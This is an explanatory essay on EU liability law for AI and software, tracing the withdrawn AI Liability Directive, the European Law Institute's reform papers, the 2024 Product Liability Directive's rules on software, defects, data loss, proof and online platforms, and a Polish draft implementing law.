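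In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Shortly before, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

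The 2022 response and the 2024 article predate the withdrawal. The 2023 book discusses the draft directive in its section on the liability of the person who caused the harm, next to the discussion of fault.

### The case for strict liability after the withdrawal

Between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, the Parliament's legal affairs committee received a study that argued for going much further. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, placed on a single operator who controls the system and benefits economically from it. Bertolini had co-written the 2021 critique of the experts' report, and that critique also favoured a single defendant.

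Machnikowski argues that harm caused by AI often involves several companies and a person working with the machine, so establishing who caused what is expensive. If one operator were strictly liable, victims would need disclosure orders and presumptions much less. He does not think the 2024 Directive solves the problem, because it still requires a defect and does not compensate for damage to the defective product itself. That damage may be the largest loss when an expensive autonomous machine is destroyed.

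Bertolini compared four options. He thought withdrawing the AI Liability Directive would lead member states to write their own incompatible rules, and pointed to Germany's legislation on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI. He thought adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse, because it would achieve little and make later reform harder. He saw a new fault-based rule for high-risk AI as an improvement, but preferred strict liability.

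Koch and colleagues had already raised the best objection in 2022. They asked why a person hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to obtain compensation than a person hit by an ordinary one, when both may have the same injuries and medical bills. They thought anyone proposing special rules for AI should answer this question, though they did not claim it was unanswerable. They also doubted that easier compensation would by itself create trust in AI, particularly if AI's supporters promote it as a way to reduce accidents.

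Bertolini's point that causes can be hard to separate is a possible answer, and Koch and colleagues themselves accepted that complexity and opacity may justify some changes to liability law. This difficulty is a good reason to help victims with proof, but a weaker reason to make an operator pay when everyone knows what happened and nobody was careless. Where national law already makes the keeper of any car strictly liable, victims of self-driving cars can use that rule too, so a separate regime would add less.

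The objection is stronger against his choice of high-risk AI as the category. In 2021 he and Episcopo complained that operators could not know in advance what counted as "significant harm". Using the AI Act's definition of high-risk AI would reduce that uncertainty. But the EU drew up that definition to decide which systems need regulatory safeguards, and it includes systems that threaten people's rights without being physically dangerous. A legislature could avoid this by listing the machines that justify strict liability, which would be closer to what Koch and colleagues had in mind.

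## What counts as a defective product: from the European Law Institute's proposals to the 2024 Directive

The AI Liability Directive failed, but the product liability proposal that the Commission published alongside it became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Producers are still strictly liable for defective products. The main changes concern what counts as a product, when a court judges its safety and what the victim has to prove. Machnikowski helped write several proposals for this reform, and his 2024 article assessed the Commission's version before the EU adopted the final text.

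### Who wrote the Institute's papers

The European Law Institute published five papers on the reform between 2021 and 2026. Christian Twigg-Flesner, a law professor at Warwick, prepared the first, *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age* (2021), in consultation with other members. Machnikowski and six co-authors wrote the second, the 2022 response. They reaffirmed Twigg-Flesner's principles and added reforms they thought necessary regardless of digital technology.

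The same seven people then wrote a complete draft law, starting from a text by Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna. The European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022) names two of them, Borghetti and Koch, as reporters and lists Machnikowski among the other members. He is again among the other members in the Institute's feedback on the Commission's text, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). In the Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), he is one of three main authors, with Koch and Wendehorst. Because these are joint papers, the 2024 article is better evidence of his own views.

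### Software and AI as products

Machnikowski's example of a downloaded game that overheats a graphics card falls outside the 1985 Directive because the game is not a product. Even if it were, a court would have to decide whether the card's owner used her computer mainly for private purposes or for work such as writing research papers.

Koch and colleagues wanted software to count as a product even if customers use it online by subscription. They thought it would be hard to justify treating a subscriber differently from someone who buys a program and receives regular updates. Machnikowski thought the Commission's proposal would solve the problem, and the final text does. It lists software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and cloud-based software. It also covers damage to property unless the producer proves that the victim uses the property exclusively for professional purposes.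 The owner of the graphics card can now claim against the game's producer, although she must still show that the game was defective and caused the damage.

The 2024 Directive does not cover damage to a product from a defective component that the product's producer built into it. A computer's owner would therefore be worse off if a faulty program that damaged it had come with the computer than if she had bought the program separately. The European Law Institute criticised this rule in 2023, using the example of a car damaged by faulty tyres. The owner can claim for the car if she bought the tyres separately, but not if they were original equipment.

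The 2024 Directive covers some data that the 2022 response would have excluded. Koch and colleagues would have left out external data, such as maps for navigation systems, partly because customers can often rely on a contract with the supplier. Machnikowski's 2016 project team had wanted to treat such data as a component. Under the Directive, information is not itself a product, but a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system can count as a component if the system's producer controls it, for example by agreeing that another company will supply it.

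The new law does not cover services as such, and it is often unclear whether an online tool is software or a service. The European Law Institute addressed this problem in 2026 because of American lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies. It tentatively suggests asking who is really using the software. The answer depends on who chose it, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the result. If a hospital uses AI to examine a tissue sample, the hospital is the user and provides a service, while the AI is a product for which its developer may be liable. If a patient uploads a photograph of her skin to a cancer detection app, she is the user and the app is a product. A companion chatbot would also be a product.

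Social media is more difficult because selecting posts may be part of a broader service. The Institute suggests that a platform could still be liable as the producer of software it developed for its own use. It relies on a 2001 case about a hospital that made a defective fluid for a transplant at another hospital under the same owner. The Court of Justice applied the product liability rules even though nobody had sold the fluid. The Institute accepts that the Court may not extend this reasoning to software closely tied to a service.

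They also distinguish between displaying information and generating it. If a platform shows a user's recipe for a skin remedy and the recipe contains a typing error, these rules do not make the platform liable for the resulting burns. If the platform's AI composes the recipe and gets the application time wrong, the software has malfunctioned and its producer may be liable.

### How safe software has to be

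Machnikowski also gives the example of a person whose computer is hacked. Under the 1985 Directive, a court would expect her to prove that the software was not secure enough. To do so, she would have to establish what level of security was appropriate at the time, which may be impossible.

Under the 2024 Directive, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, the product's ability to learn and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Machnikowski thought the basic definition in the Commission's proposal was hardly clearer than the old one. He considered this unavoidable, because judges must decide case by case, but he expected the longer list of factors to help, particularly if standards for cybersecurity emerged.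 The EU has since adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires producers to provide security updates. A victim of hacking may therefore be able to point to a specific duty that the producer breached.

Many AI mistakes have no comparable benchmark. In 2026 the Institute observed that defects are exceptional in traditional products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable. A cancer detection app is therefore not defective merely because it misses one tumour. National courts will have to decide how reliable people are entitled to expect it to be. They can judge the app by how it behaves, without examining its code or comparing it with a hypothetical correct version. Until the Court of Justice decides, it will remain disputed whether they may also weigh the app's risks against its benefits.

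The Institute's 2022 draft clarified that a product would automatically be defective if it was less safe than its design, which would have made some cases easier. The final definition does not include this rule.

### Defects that appear after sale

Koch and colleagues wanted to narrow the defence for defects that arise after sale. The producer would have to show that the defect was absent both when it put the product on the market and when the producer or an affiliated company last updated the product. The victim would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the original software or in an update.

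Machnikowski approved of the Commission's more flexible approach, which the 2024 Directive largely follows. Producers cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as this was within their control. The producer of the burglar alarm that failed after a firmware update could therefore no longer defend itself by showing that the alarm was sound when it left the factory. Control includes services that another company supplies with the producer's consent. Making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand is not enough.

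Koch and colleagues wanted to abolish the rule that ends a victim's rights after ten years. The Commission proposed extending the limit to 15 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. The Institute doubted that this would satisfy the European Court of Human Rights, which had ruled against a similar Swiss limit in 2014. The final text allows 25 years for these injuries and keeps the ten-year limit for other claims.

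### The development risk defence for products that learn

The 2024 Directive keeps the development risk defence. Koch and colleagues had questioned whether the law needed it. If it stayed, they wanted the law to specify what knowledge counts, because much more information is available now than when the EU drafted the 1985 Directive.

In a 1997 opinion, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, suggested that producers could not be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. The Institute replied in its 2023 feedback that such a paper may now be easy to find online and translate automatically. The Commission had added "objective" before "state of scientific and technical knowledge", but this does not specify how widely a producer has to search. The final text has the same wording.

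The Commission also wanted to make the defence available in every member state. The Institute objected that Finland, France, Luxembourg and Spain would have to introduce or extend it against their earlier choices. The legislators conceded this point and let member states keep existing rules that exclude the defence. Member states may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if these serve the public interest and are proportionate.

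Machnikowski mainly objected that the proposal did not clearly deal with products that become unsafe by learning. He thought the defence should not be available for them. Suppose a robot lawnmower learns from its owner's corrections to ignore an obstacle sensor in long grass, and then injures a child. Under the 2024 Directive, the producer cannot escape liability by showing that the mower was safe when sold, because the producer designed it to learn. But the producer might still argue that nobody could have discovered that the mower would learn to do this.

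The final text does not expressly rule out that argument. A court could reject it by treating the defect as the mower's ability to unlearn a safety function, which the producer could have discovered before sale. The Institute's 2026 paper supports part of this reasoning, since it treats a potentially hazardous ability to learn as a possible defect in itself. But it applies the point to the defence for defects that arise after sale, not to the development risk defence. Machnikowski's objection therefore still applies, although courts could reach the result he wanted.

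### Lost and stolen data

Koch and colleagues proposed compensating people for lost data. They recognised that the loss may be small if the victim has another copy. They would have left to national law any compensation for emotional harm, such as the distress of losing family photographs. The Institute's 2022 draft also covered leaked data.

The Commission proposed covering the loss or corruption of data unless the victim used it exclusively for professional purposes. Machnikowski wrote that it was unclear whether this included the consequences of a leak. The 2024 Directive covers only the destruction and corruption of data, so it does not include them. It also excludes data that the victim uses for both private and professional purposes, which the proposal would have covered.

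Under the 2024 Directive, if hackers exploit a defect to destroy the private photographs on a computer, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, but she cannot claim if the hackers only copy them. EU data protection law may help if a company was handling the data, but the Institute pointed out that it does not help when the data was simply stored on the victim's own device.

### Proving the defect and its effects

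The owner of a hacked device may also struggle to get evidence, since the producer holds much of it. Koch and colleagues suggested duties to keep and disclose records, as well as two special rules for connected devices. If contracts linked the producers, the victim would only have to prove that the devices as a group were defective. If a producer blamed external data for the accident, it would have to prove that the data was the cause and that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter out the error.

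The 2024 Directive does not contain these two rules, but it eases proof more generally. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence, and if the producer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the victim has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind. The producer can rebut all of these presumptions.

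A general rule also applies when proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it. Machnikowski considered this the most important of the new rules on proof. He called the Commission's version a good starting point that needed refinement.

In its feedback, which Machnikowski helped to write, the Institute criticised the proposal for not specifying whether proof had to be difficult for the particular victim or for anyone in her position. It also considered the standard of proof inconsistent. The victim had to show only that a defect was "likely", which suggests a probability of 51%, but on the basis of "sufficiently relevant evidence", which would mean more than that in most countries. The final text drops the phrase about evidence. It does not define "excessive difficulties",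 but its preamble gives examples, including a case in which the victim would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This meets much of the criticism, though courts in different countries may still apply the rule differently.

National law also still governs some of the hardest questions about causation. A victim may prove that both the software and the hardware were defective but be unable to show which one caused the harm, or a user may decide to follow a chatbot's dangerous advice. In 2026 the Institute noted that neither the old nor the new EU rules settle who is liable in such cases.

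### The charger from an online platform

Machnikowski's last example is a person who gets an electric shock from a phone charger made by a company outside the EU. The victim bought the charger on a global trading platform, which stored and delivered it. Under the 1985 Directive, she can sue the producer, if she can identify it, but not the platform.

Koch and colleagues had suggested considering liability for platforms with a predominant influence over sellers, at least when they enable consumers to buy from outside the EU. The Institute's 2022 draft turned this into a rule. A platform would be liable if there was no importer or authorised representative in the EU and the platform led consumers to believe that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

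The Commission applied a similar test but put platforms near the end of the list of possible defendants, after "fulfilment service providers". These are companies that perform at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for a product they do not own. Machnikowski called the treatment of platforms the least successful part of the proposal. He argued that platforms can play a large part in bringing defective products into the EU and that consumers form expectations of safety because of them. A warehouse company may have almost no control over what enters the EU. In its feedback, the Institute asked the legislators to reverse the order.

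They did not do so. Under the 2024 Directive, a platform that has no other role in supplying the product is liable only if it gives consumers the misleading impression described above and then fails to name a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. EUbusiness says the new rules ensure that victims can always claim against somebody in the EU, including when they buy through a platform, but this seems too optimistic. If a seller outside the EU posts the charger directly to the victim and the platform makes clear that it is only an intermediary, there may be nobody in the EU to sue.

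The victim in Machnikowski's example would probably do better. The platform stored and dispatched the charger, so it would count as a fulfilment service provider and would be liable to her if there was no importer or authorised representative in the EU. Its liability would rest on this storage and dispatch, not on its influence over the sale.

### The Polish draft

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. In Poland, a draft by the Civil Law Codification Commission (Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego), *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (2026), would replace the Civil Code's provisions on product liability.

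The draft makes the producer liable for harm caused by the dangerous properties of a "dangerous product" (*produkt niebezpieczny*), the Civil Code's existing term for what EU law calls a defective product. A kitchen knife is not a dangerous product merely because it is sharp, but one whose blade comes loose in normal use probably is. The draft also covers software, and its definition of a producer suits software because it includes a person who "develops" a product as well as one who manufactures it.

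When proof is excessively difficult, the draft lowers the standard of proof, whereas the 2024 Directive uses a presumption. The practical difference may be small, because under both approaches the victim has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. In 2023 the Institute itself described the Commission's version as lowering the standard to "mere likelihood". But the 2024 Directive also lets the producer rebut the presumption, so Polish courts would have to give producers an equivalent opportunity to answer the victim's evidence.

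The bill was published on 27 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Product regulation and compliance update series* (2026). It was still a bill when Rzeczpospolita reported on it in September, and it is unclear whether parliament has passed it since. Machnikowski belongs to the Codification Commission, but the draft carries only the Commission's name, so it is not known how much of it is his work.
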